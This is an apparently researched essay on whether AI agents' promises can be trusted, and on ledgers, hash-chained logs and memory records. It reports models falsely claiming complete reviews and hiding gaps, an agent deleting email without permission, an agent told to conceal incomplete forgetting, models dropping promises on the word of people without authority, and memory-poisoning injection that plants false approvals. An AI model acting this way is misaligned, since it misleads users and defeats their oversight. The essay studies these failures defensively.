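Shin also claims that nobody who reads only the agent's text, human or machine, can ever reliably detect the gap. The argument relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let B be what the agent did, Y the text it produced and f(Y) any verdict based on that text. Then

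I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The verdict can't contain more information about the agent's behaviour than the text does. This sets an upper limit on detection, but the limit is zero only if the text reveals nothing about the behaviour.

Shin defines the gap as B − E[B|Y], the part of the behaviour B that the text Y doesn't predict, and assumes that this remainder is independent of the text. It follows trivially that the text carries zero information about the gap. But a user wants to know about the behaviour itself, and the text may well contain clues to that.

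Suppose half of all agents read the emails individually, as they promised, and the other half use a bulk search. Of those that read individually, 80% mention a detail that a bulk search would usually miss, compared with 30% of the others. A user who sees such a detail should raise the probability that the agent kept its promise from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) ≈ 73%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out getting more information from the text than it contains.

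Shin's experiment suggests that readers can tell very little from an agent's text about whether it followed a procedure. Nine people without special expertise read the text from 29 sessions and judged whether each showed real, partial or false compliance. They agreed with each other only slightly more than by chance. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure.

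This result is worse than guessing, since picking one of the three labels at random would have identified about five of the 15. The readers seem to have leaned towards suspicion, so their failure doesn't show that the text was uninformative. Language models given the same task scored 40–53% on average, and the best scored 60%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, but answering "real compliance" every time would have scored 52%, only two or three sessions fewer than the best model. Automatic scoring of the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate.

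The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues provide better evidence because they covered newer models and many more runs. Only 32% of those reviews were complete, so before reading an agent's report, a user should assume a 32% chance that the review is complete. If the user rules out the 152 runs in which the agent admitted leaving something out, the figure rises to 37% of the remaining 988. Looking for an admission helps only a little because most agents that left something out didn't admit it.

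How much it helps depends on the model.

| Model | Chance of a complete review before reading the report | Chance if the report admits no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 37% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were about equally thorough, but Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of the 61 reviews it left incomplete, and GPT-5.6-sol in only 3 of 59. An agent that admits its failures thus makes its other reports more believable. These figures come from long reviews that the researchers designed to be demanding, so a report on a simple task deserves more confidence.

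Making agents more thorough didn't make them more honest about what they had missed. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In a separate experiment, the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the work to other agents. This made the models more likely to open every file, but when they still missed some, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

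A likely cause is that training rewards work that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues note that when OpenAI's older model o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Perhaps the remedy didn't carry over because these reviews were tedious rather than impossible.

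A user can ask for evidence that would be hard to produce without doing the work, such as one specific finding from each file, and check a few of the answers. The tool-call log is better evidence, as long as the agent can't alter it.

### Can a good character vouch for a promise?

A trained habit of keeping promises could make up for a company's weak financial motive, but it makes a promise credible only if the user can tell that the agent has the habit.

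The philosopher David Gauthier analysed this problem for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), comparing cheats with people who keep agreements whenever they expect the other side to do so. In Gauthier's numerical example, a person gets 1 for cheating a partner who cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if the partner cheats them. Let r be the share of keepers in the population, a the chance that two keepers recognise each other and cooperate, and b the chance that a keeper mistakes a cheat for a keeper and loses out. Being a keeper then pays better than being a cheat if

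a/b > (1 + r)/r

If half the population are keepers, they do better than cheats only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If nobody can tell the two types apart, these rates are equal and keepers never do better. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can't read their character perfectly but can do better than guess.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt make people keep promises against their immediate interest. He also argued that these emotions help people find partners, because the emotions show in ways that are hard to fake, such as blushing. Frank and two colleagues later found that people who had talked with strangers for half an hour could predict better than chance which of those strangers would cheat in a one-off game.

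A language model has no involuntary sign of insincerity, such as a blush. Training shapes its tone along with everything else it writes, so an unreliable model can produce a sincere-sounding "I promise" as easily as a reliable one. How conscientious an assistant sounds is therefore poor evidence that it will keep its promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, includes keeping commitments among the basic norms Claude should respect. It also holds Claude to the standards of a good professional, who does what they said they would do and is honest about what they did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, addresses the matter through honesty, telling models not to mislead users and to be open about their capabilities and actions.

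Users can hold the company to these documents, but they are only statements of intent. Opus 5 admitted a larger share of its incomplete reviews than any other model in Smyth and colleagues' test. It still falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs, which is far from how the professional described in the constitution would behave. The test may have been harder for Anthropic's models because the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

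Research on how well character training carries over to new situations has had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test based on fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits.

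Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible because some kinds of training generalize much better than others, and developers can't yet count on training to generalize. Neither account is specifically about keeping promises to users.

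Testers can put a model, unlike a person, in the same situation a thousand times, with and without a reason to break its promise, and publish how often it breaks the promise. This could make its character as visible as Gauthier's argument requires. But the tests would have to use promises like the ones users rely on, because Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke most of them in another. The results would also apply only to the version tested.

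### How people respond to promises

People tend to believe promises, and they are often right to when the promise comes from another person. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this with a two-player game in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A can end the game with $5 each or let player B decide. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 unless it lands on one. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B was selfish or the roll was unlucky, much as a user often can't tell why an assistant failed.

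When the players couldn't communicate, 56% of As trusted B and 44% of Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, these figures rose to 74% and 67%. The messages didn't bind B or change the payoffs, and the players stayed anonymous, so B had no reputation to protect. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the result to guilt, because B believes that A is counting on the roll and doesn't want to let A down.

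Christoph Vanberg tested a different explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Players exchanged messages, and then some of them got a new partner. The player making the decision knew about the switch and could read what another player had promised the new partner. People were more likely to be generous to someone they had made a promise to themselves. They were no more generous to a new partner who was counting on another player's promise, even though that partner's expectations were just as high. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word, not just about meeting expectations.

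An assistant whose model has changed is in much the same position as Vanberg's switched players. Its memory file contains a promise made by another model, which the user still expects to be kept. If models have picked up the human tendency to feel bound only by one's own promises, they might give an inherited promise less weight. This is speculative, but an operator could easily guard against it by wording the saved entry as the assistant's current obligation rather than as a record of what an earlier version said.

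People also respond to promises from machines, especially after a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner studied this in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), using a simulated building evacuation in which a robot guide had already performed badly once. An apology or a promise to do better had little effect straight after the mistake, but it persuaded many more people if the robot made it later, when they had to decide whether to follow. The robot was equally competent in both cases, so the timing of a promise can increase trust without making the machine more trustworthy.

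In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded each time with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Promises did about as well as apologies and explanations, and denials did worst. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow found in *Promises and Lies* (2006) that trust between people could recover after a run of selfish behaviour if good behaviour followed, and that a promise to change sped this up. When the person had also lied, trust never fully recovered. If users treat assistants the same way, a false "Done, I've cancelled it" will do more lasting damage than an honest report of failure.

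An assistant can apologise convincingly even if nothing about it has changed. OpenClaw told Summer Yue that it wouldn't delete her email without permission again. She would have had a reason to believe this if the agent had saved the rule where compaction couldn't remove it, or if she had withdrawn its permission to delete. Without such a change, she had no more reason to believe the new promise than the agent's original agreement to wait for her approval.

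## What does a written record of promises achieve?

If an assistant promises to cancel a free trial on Friday and writes the promise down, it can read the record on Friday to see what it promised, and the user can read it afterwards to check whether the assistant delivered. A record can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for the other. The assistant's own notes may be enough to get the trial cancelled, but they prove little in a dispute because the assistant could have written anything in them. A full history of the assistant's actions in a company archive would settle most disputes, but it wouldn't get the trial cancelled if the assistant never reads it.

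A commitment ledger lists an agent's open promises, with the person owed, the condition and the current status. The agent consults it before acting and has to be able to update it as promises are closed. An audit log records events in order for everyone else to consult, and nobody should be able to change it without other people noticing.

### Who may cancel a promise

A record of promises is accurate only if it is updated when someone releases the agent from a promise, so the agent has to know who can do that. Suppose the agent has promised a user that it will cancel a trial before the charge, and the user's partner, who shares the agent, writes, "Don't cancel the trial, I'm halfway through a series." The agent made its promise to the user, who may still want to avoid the charge.

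Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use the word "standing" for the right to release an agent from a promise. For a promise c owed to a creditor y, under an operator's policy π, the people with standing are

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

The creditor has standing to cancel a promise, and so does anyone whom the creditor or the operator's policy has authorised. Rank alone makes no difference. A manager can't cancel a promise the agent made to an employee unless the policy allows it, but a junior colleague can if the employee put them in charge of the matter. The partner can't call off the Friday cancellation unless the user has left the decision to them, so the assistant should ask the user.

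The assistant should handle other messages about a promise differently. If the partner writes "she told me she wants to keep it", that is evidence of what the user wants, and the assistant should check with her. Anyone could claim that the streaming service has already closed the account, and the assistant should check the account before dropping the task. If the user cancels the promise and the partner then writes "go ahead after all", the promise stays cancelled, because the partner can't release the promise and so can't revive it either.

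The question also comes up for an assistant with only one user, because it reads messages from other people. A sender might tell the assistant that it may clear out the inbox, but has no authority over the promise about deletions.

### Two opposite errors

Wei and colleagues use the term "unauthorised release" for when an agent drops a promise on the instructions of someone who had no right to cancel it. They use "override" for when an agent carries out a promise that the person it was made to has already cancelled. A fair test has to measure both errors, because an agent could avoid the first by never dropping a promise and the second by dropping every promise.

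Wei and colleagues ran their test in a simulated workplace chat. A team member asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as order 12 monitor arms when the supplier's quote comes in. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves to keep it the same in every version. After some unrelated chat, the request is either cancelled or left in place. One or twenty steps later, an automated message announces that the quote has arrived, and the researchers check whether the assistant places the order.

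The experiment had 1,440 episodes, one for each combination of 15 situations, two policies (one of which didn't mention cancellations), two waiting times, eight kinds of task and three wordings. Two of the kinds of task were used to develop the prompts, so the results come from the other 1,080 episodes. The table shows the error rates when the agent had no policy on who may cancel.

| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise | Dropped a promise, without asking, on the word of someone without standing | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled |
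|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column is a baseline, showing promises dropped when nobody had cancelled them. Llama dropped about as many in that case as when the wrong person had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting its promises rather than obeying that person. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from a flaw in the test. One task asked the agent to post an announcement without giving the text, and the scoring counted the model's sensible request for the text as a dropped promise.

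Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma typically accepted a cancellation and then lost track of it. In one episode the agent replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and booked the room a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the conversation but did what the latest speaker told them. When a colleague with no standing to cancel the promise did so directly, they dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs respectively. But when the colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the person owed the promise 92% of the time.

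Letting the smaller models reason before answering had much the same effect as using a larger model. Gemma's override rate fell from 53% to 9%, but its rate of unauthorised releases, after subtracting the baseline, rose from 11% to 46%. It had become better at following the conversation, including the parts it should have questioned. Five of the six models also acted on a bystander's "go ahead after all" in at least two thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

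### Why a ledger needs a rule

One remedy is to state the rule in the agent's instructions. Wei and colleagues added a paragraph saying that only the requester, or someone the requester had named, could cancel a request. A manager had no automatic authority, and the agent had to check with the requester if anyone else tried to cancel. GPT-6.1 Sol's unauthorised releases fell from 28% to 1%. Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 64% to 21%, which is no higher than the rate at which it dropped promises anyway. But Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of cancelled promises, and GPT-6 Luna's override rate rose from 21% to 49%. Perhaps the paragraph made GPT-6 Luna reluctant to accept cancellations even from the requester.

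Reminding the agent of its promises can also backfire if the reminders are out of date. When the researchers followed every message with a note describing the promise and naming the person owed, Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed the commitment as open after that person had cancelled it. The rate fell to 32% when the researchers added a status line and kept it accurate.

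In a real product nobody corrects the agent's ledger, so the researchers had five of the models keep their own, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out a cancelled promise. The agent had one tool to add a promise and another to mark it as open, released, done or on hold, and it saw its ledger after every message. Override nearly disappeared in most models, falling from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 21% to 0% for GPT-6 Luna. But without the policy, in 42% to 85% of runs the models marked a promise as released because someone without the authority to release it said so, and then acted on that entry. Gemma's rate of unauthorised releases, measured above the baseline, rose from 11% to 55%.

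The next table gives each model's strict accuracy. A run counts as correct only if the agent did the right thing with the promise. If the agent dropped the promise because the creditor's delegate had cancelled it or the task had turned out to be impossible, it also had to tell the creditor.

| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
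| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 39% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 27% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 43% | 49% | 83% |

The policy and the ledger correct different mistakes. The policy lets the agent work out which cancellations to write down, and the ledger keeps them in view for when the condition comes true. For GPT-6 Luna, the ledger alone added 14 percentage points and the policy alone added 20. Adding these gains together would give 63% accuracy, but with both the model reached 83% and no longer recorded any false releases. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate with the policy alone (81%). The combination also beat the sum of the separate gains in the other four models, but it improved on the policy alone by only 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error.

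These results probably overstate how much the ledger helps. The researchers wrote the entry for the original promise, so the test didn't measure whether an agent would have recorded it on its own. The small models that Tang and colleagues tested often claimed to have saved something when they hadn't. The longest episodes had only 29 steps, and the software displayed the ledger after every one. In a long job, the software would have to keep the ledger outside the text that compaction shortens, or the agent could lose its promises along with the user's rules.

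### How a log exposes later changes

Suppose the user complains on Friday that the trial has become a paid subscription, and the ledger lists the promise as "released by user, Wednesday". The user doesn't remember releasing it. The agent may have made an honest mistake on Wednesday, or someone may have changed the entry after the complaint. An ordinary ledger can't show which happened, because anyone with access can rewrite it.

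A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma produces a different one. With a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). With H for the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ for three entries, the fingerprints are

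h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Real SHA-256 fingerprints have 64 characters. The ones below are invented and shortened to four.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: promised to cancel the trial on Friday before noon | 7c1e |
| 2 | Monday: promised not to delete email without asking | b20f |
| 3 | Friday: cancelled the trial | 94d3 |

Suppose the assistant has deleted some newsletters without asking, and the operator tries to soften the broken promise by changing the second entry to "promised not to delete important email without asking".

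1. The new text produces a different fingerprint, say c85a instead of b20f.
2. The third fingerprint no longer fits, because it came from combining b20f with the third entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.
3. To hide the mismatch, the operator recalculates the third fingerprint as well, which changes it from 94d3 to, say, 1d77. The chain is consistent again.
4. A user who received the fingerprint 94d3 on Friday compares it with 1d77 and knows that somebody has changed the log.

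The user can detect the change only because they have a fingerprint that the operator can't alter. If the operator holds the only copy of everything, it can rewrite the whole chain undetected. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, dealt with this by printing a fingerprint every week in the small ads of the *New York Times*. An assistant's operator could include the latest fingerprint in a confirmation email. A fingerprint reveals changes only to entries that existed when the user received it, so a user who last got one on Monday couldn't detect a change to an entry made the following Friday.

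A chain is inconvenient for a company with many users. To check that the log still contains one entry, a user has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which means reading the later entries, including other people's. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented a structure in the late 1970s that avoids this. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, called the root. For the same three entries:

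f₁ = H(e₁), f₂ = H(e₂), f₃ = H(e₃)

m = H(f₁, f₂)

root = H(m, f₃)

To prove that the promise about email is in the log, the operator sends the user only f₁ and f₃. The user calculates f₂ from their own copy of the promise, combines it with f₁ to get m, and combines m with f₃ to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator published, the log contains the promise with exactly that wording. Each level of the tree has half as many fingerprints as the level below it, so a proof for a log of a million entries requires only about 20 fingerprints.

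The user can also check that the log has only grown. On Monday it had two entries and its root was m. On Friday the operator sends f₃, and the user combines it with the m they saved. If the result matches Friday's root, Monday's entries are still in the log, unchanged.

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites, under a system called Certificate Transparency. Anyone can search those logs for certificates issued by mistake or by fraud. However, an operator could keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the user and the other to an auditor. The user and the auditor would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received.

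### False and missing entries

The mathematics works the same way whether an entry is true or false. Suppose the streaming service's confirmation page never loaded on Friday, but the assistant still wrote "cancelled the trial". The log would preserve that false statement unchanged. This has some value because it proves what the assistant claimed and when, so the company can't later deny it, but the user still has to pay for the subscription.

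Entries can also be missing. If the operator removes an entry after the user has received a later fingerprint, the fingerprints no longer match, but this check can't detect an event that nobody recorded. To make unrecorded events less likely, the operator can have the software that carries out the agent's commands log each command before executing it. The agent then can't delete an email without leaving a trace, as long as it has no other way to access the mailbox.

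When the assistant makes a promise, the operator can immediately send the user a receipt for it with the wording and its fingerprint. If no receipt arrives on Monday, the user knows that the log may not include the promise and still has four days to set an alarm.

Missing entries matter much more for the promise about email than for the cancellation. One true entry is enough to show that the assistant cancelled the trial. To show that it never deleted email without asking, the log has to include everything the assistant did in the mailbox while it had access. A log that records 99.9% of deletions may still miss the only one that broke the promise.

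### Who should keep the log?

An agent's own log is the easiest record to produce but the weakest evidence. The agent may record something false by mistake, as the models did when they marked promises as released because a bystander said they were. An agent that misreports its work to the user may well misreport it in its log too.

The operator can record the commands that passed through its software, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it did. Shin's study of agents that agreed to one procedure and used another relied on this kind of log. Microsoft does something similar for business customers of its Copilot assistant, recording each update to Copilot's memory in an audit log that the customer's security analysts can search. The stated aim is to trace a memory from the content Copilot processed to what it saved and how that affected later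 conversations. A company that suspected someone had tampered with its assistant's memory could find out when the entry appeared. People who use an assistant at home have no security analysts, and they would depend on the operator's records in any dispute with it.

An independent party has the least reason to distort the record. The streaming service knows whether the account is closed, the bank knows whether a charge went through, and the mail provider may know which program deleted a message. None of them knows what the assistant promised, so the user needs both their records and a copy of the promise.

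A dispute over Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, shows how much an independent record would help. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read private messages on a Mac without permission, and Meta denied it. Manton Reece, a Mac software developer, writes in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026) that Muse made up its own explanation, which involved Aten's notifications. When Reece tried to read the message database with test code, macOS blocked it unless the user had granted full disk access. Trying through another program produced a permission request that Aten would have noticed.

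Reece concludes that Muse probably didn't read the messages without permission, but adds that it is very hard to establish afterwards what went wrong. Reece's test shows what macOS normally allows, but not which permissions were active on Aten's computer that day. A dated record of permissions kept by the operating system could have settled this. Muse's account and Meta's denial could not, because both came from the side whose conduct was in question.

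### What users can inspect in today's assistants

Memory pages are the closest thing most users have to a record of an agent's promises. They contain listed memories and inferred profiles. A listed memory is a separate statement that the user can check, such as "cancel streaming trial on Friday". An inferred profile is the system's interpretation of the user, built from many conversations, and is much harder to check or dispute.

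Muse relies heavily on inference. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), based on Muse's internal instructions, describes files about the user and the user's contacts that the agent updates every hour. The files cover disputes and alliances among friends, goals the user has never stated, and the kinds of prompts the user responds to. In one internal example, a user "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Meta didn't dispute these findings. Users can open the files and session logs in a file browser, which is unusually transparent, but TIME doubts that most of them know this.

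Reading the stored text is more reliable than asking the assistant about it. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. The rule stayed in the tool's memory file for months after it had stopped being useful, and the tool silently left out important papers. Illingworth found the rule by reading the file, and writes that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed it.

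Files are convenient for this kind of check. *Agent memory*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, points out that people can read and edit them and keep successive versions. But old decisions, duplicates and guesses also pile up in the same file, making its contents harder to trust even though everyone can read them. AAIF proposes keeping approved instructions, lasting information and temporary notes apart. It would make sense to keep open promises separate too, so that users can see what the assistant still has to do without searching through unrelated notes.

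An edit history lets users see whether the record of a promise has been changed. ChatGPT's background process can rewrite a planned trip as a past one. This is usually a sensible guess, but the passage of time doesn't prove that the trip took place. If such a process changed "will cancel the trial on Friday" to "cancelled the trial on Friday" when the trial had not been cancelled, a broken promise would be recorded as kept. There is no sign that this has happened, but a user could detect it only by seeing the earlier version. The newer Gemini page shows a history of changes. Users of other assistants can save a dated copy of anything important.

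Exporting a memory gives the user a copy that the company can't revise. Muse users, for example, can ask for a copy of its files. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines a tool that Google introduced in March 2026 for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user pastes a prompt from Google into the old assistant, then pastes the reply into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the reply was a "User Onboarding Memory Log" that the old assistant had compiled from months of chats. Gaertner objects that such a log contains more of "what a system decided you meant" than of what the user said. It also lacks anything the old assistant left out of its reply. A user about to switch can check for omissions by asking separately for a list of unfinished tasks and comparing it with the old assistant's schedule.

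Of the controls users have, deletion works least as they would expect. Claude's saved memories remain after the chats they came from are deleted. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that a ChatGPT memory summary based on a deleted chat can last another 30 days. Copies may also remain on the user's device. *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a Georgia Tech team recovered deleted conversations from AI apps that store them locally. Such leftovers might occasionally help a user prove what an assistant promised, but they are unreliable, and they are a privacy risk for anyone who deleted a chat to keep it private.

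### What Muse's "Forget" does

"I'll forget that" is also a promise, and a user can hardly check whether the agent has kept it. In late 2026 a claim circulated that one agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release from the Montreal research institute Mila, attributes the claim to "an investigation" but names neither the investigation nor the agent.

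The release places the investigation in the same week as the story of a chief executive whose agent posted his bank balances in his company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) covered that story on 7 October. TIME's investigation of Muse, published on 6 October, includes a passage about forgetting, so it is very probably the original source.

TIME's findings differ from the claim in the press release. TIME reported that when a user asks Muse to forget something, the message in which the user mentioned it may remain visible in the chat. Muse concealed this limit of its function from the user, not the messages themselves. Its instructions included "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible" and told it not to describe this as a failure to erase something.

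The original version is in some ways more worrying for a user who relies on Muse's promises. Many systems delete incompletely, and a user who knows this can delete the message as well, but here the developer told the agent not to volunteer that the deletion was incomplete. A company that wanted its agent's promises to be credible would have the agent say which copies it had removed and which remained.

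Outside tests could also check such promises. According to the press release, Mila and Mozilla have developed a standard card on which developers state what a memory system stores and what users can delete. They have also built a test that scores memory systems on privacy, user control and security as well as performance. A tester could save a fact, ask the agent to forget it and then search every store for it, which would be more informative than relying on the agent's reply.

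### When the record itself is corrupted

A ledger or memory lets an agent's past promises influence its future actions, but it also lets anyone who can write in it influence those actions. An attacker can hide text in a web page or email that instructs an assistant to save a false memory. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant stores the attacker's sentence and can follow it weeks later in an unrelated conversation. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT, planting a memory that made its Mac app send everything in later chats to a server he controlled.

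An attacker could defeat the promise about email just by planting a line such as "the user has approved all deletions" in the record. A hash chain would not protect against this, because it would preserve the planted line too.

Agents can also corrupt their own records. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during training some of its models had written instructions into their summaries that could mislead the agent continuing the task (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*).

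A common defence is to record where each entry came from. AAIF's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* compares an agent's memory to a program's components, each of which has a producer, a version and a level of trust. Recording the source of every release in the ledger helps enforce the rule about standing. The software can require that a release of the promise about email come from a message the user typed, and reject one from a web page or the agent's own summary. That check has to run outside the model, because a model fooled by a planted instruction might also approve the instruction.

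Entries that were correct when the user wrote them can also cause trouble, as Illingworth's outdated research rule did. Keeping more notes doesn't necessarily make a memory better, either. Illingworth cites an Anthropic report in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. The model that kept 413 memory files won one badge, while the one that kept nine files won four. With only two models, the difference may have little to do with the files, but an agent with hundreds of notes has more chances to miss the one that matters. A ledger should therefore give each promise an end date or a review date, and the agent should ask the user about any promise whose date has passed.

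### How much should the log contain?

A log detailed enough to settle any dispute would contain much of the user's private life, and the company that kept it could leak it or use it for other purposes. In October 2026, Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse conversations after researchers had accessed 6,800 of them, some with internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Users had chosen to share those chats with at least someone. A central store of everyone's transcripts would be a much bigger target.

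A written record can also put other people's privacy at risk. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The reminder was useful, but the sister had chosen a service that keeps outsiders from reading her messages, and had presumably not agreed to let Meta's agent process them. A log of why the agent sent the reminder would have created another copy of her message.

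Much of this conflict disappears if the log records promises and actions instead of conversations. For the Friday cancellation, it needs the wording of the promise, the time of the attempt and the service's confirmation number. For the promise about email, it needs the time of each deletion, an identifier for the message and a reference to the user's approval, but not the text of any email. A log this small can't show why the assistant deleted something, so an engineer looking for the fault would still want the transcript. The operator could ask the user to share it after a complaint instead of keeping everyone's transcripts.

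A tamper-evident log can also allow deletion. The operator stores the text of each entry separately, together with a long random number, and puts only the fingerprint of the two in the log. When the user asks for deletion, the operator erases the text and the number. The fingerprint stays, so the rest of the log can still be verified, but the fingerprint no longer reveals anything about the deleted text. Promises are predictable, so without the random number someone could calculate the fingerprint of "promised to cancel the trial on Friday" and look for a match. Deletion also destroys the evidence of the promise, unless the user keeps a copy of both the text and the number.

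Encryption involves a similar trade-off. Meta told TIME that it planned to offer Muse users encryption that would prevent even the company from reading their data. Users could still show their own records to an auditor, but the company could no longer search everyone's records for broken promises, so it might not notice that an update had made its agent less reliable. It could instead collect only counts from each agent, such as how many promises fell due in a week and how many the agent marked as done. But those counts would come from the agents' own ledgers, so the company would also need to check a sample against outside evidence, with those users' consent.

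How long to keep an entry depends on how long a breach could go unnoticed. The record of the Friday cancellation can be discarded once a bank statement has arrived without a charge, perhaps five weeks later. The user may not notice an unauthorised deletion until they look for an old receipt at tax time, so a record of deletions should last at least a year. That record needs so little detail that keeping it for a year reduces the user's privacy far less than keeping the mailbox's contents for a week.

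## Can reputation discipline an agent that can be replaced?

A log can prove to one user that an assistant broke its promise, but losing that user may not cost the operator much. In the earlier example, an operator could earn $150 by steering a hotel booking and risked losing only a $38 relationship with the user. Reputation deters the operator by also putting its business with other users at risk. If the deceived user tells other people and three of them leave too, the operator loses 4 × $38 = $152, which is more than it earned by steering the booking.

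### Merchants and online auctions

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily lie about the price they had got. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argues that reputation kept these agents honest, because the traders hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Around 1055, word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute Greif's account and argue that the traders also relied on courts, so reputation alone may not have kept agents honest.

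The merchants' boycott could work only if the agent couldn't take on a new identity, the reports about the agent were true, and merchants acted on them. But an AI agent's operator can rename it in minutes, and anyone can make up a report about it. Most users probably don't look up an assistant's record before asking it to set a reminder.

Online auctions show that reputation can work among strangers even when feedback is imperfect. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser examined eBay sales from 1999 in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (2002). Buyers left feedback on about half of the sales, and about 99% of it was positive. Some may have held back complaints because sellers could rate them in return. Even so, a seller's record helped predict whether later sales would go wrong. In a later experiment, Resnick and other colleagues sold matched lots of vintage postcards under an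 established seller's name and under new names. Buyers paid the established seller about 8% more, so they were taking the seller's record into account.

### Starting again under a new name

A seller with a ruined record can open a new account, a practice economists call whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyses the harm this does to everyone else.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers take their place. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

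When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This stops working when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer with a clean record. The group could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single breach, but in a large group somebody will soon break the rules by mistake and end cooperation for everyone.

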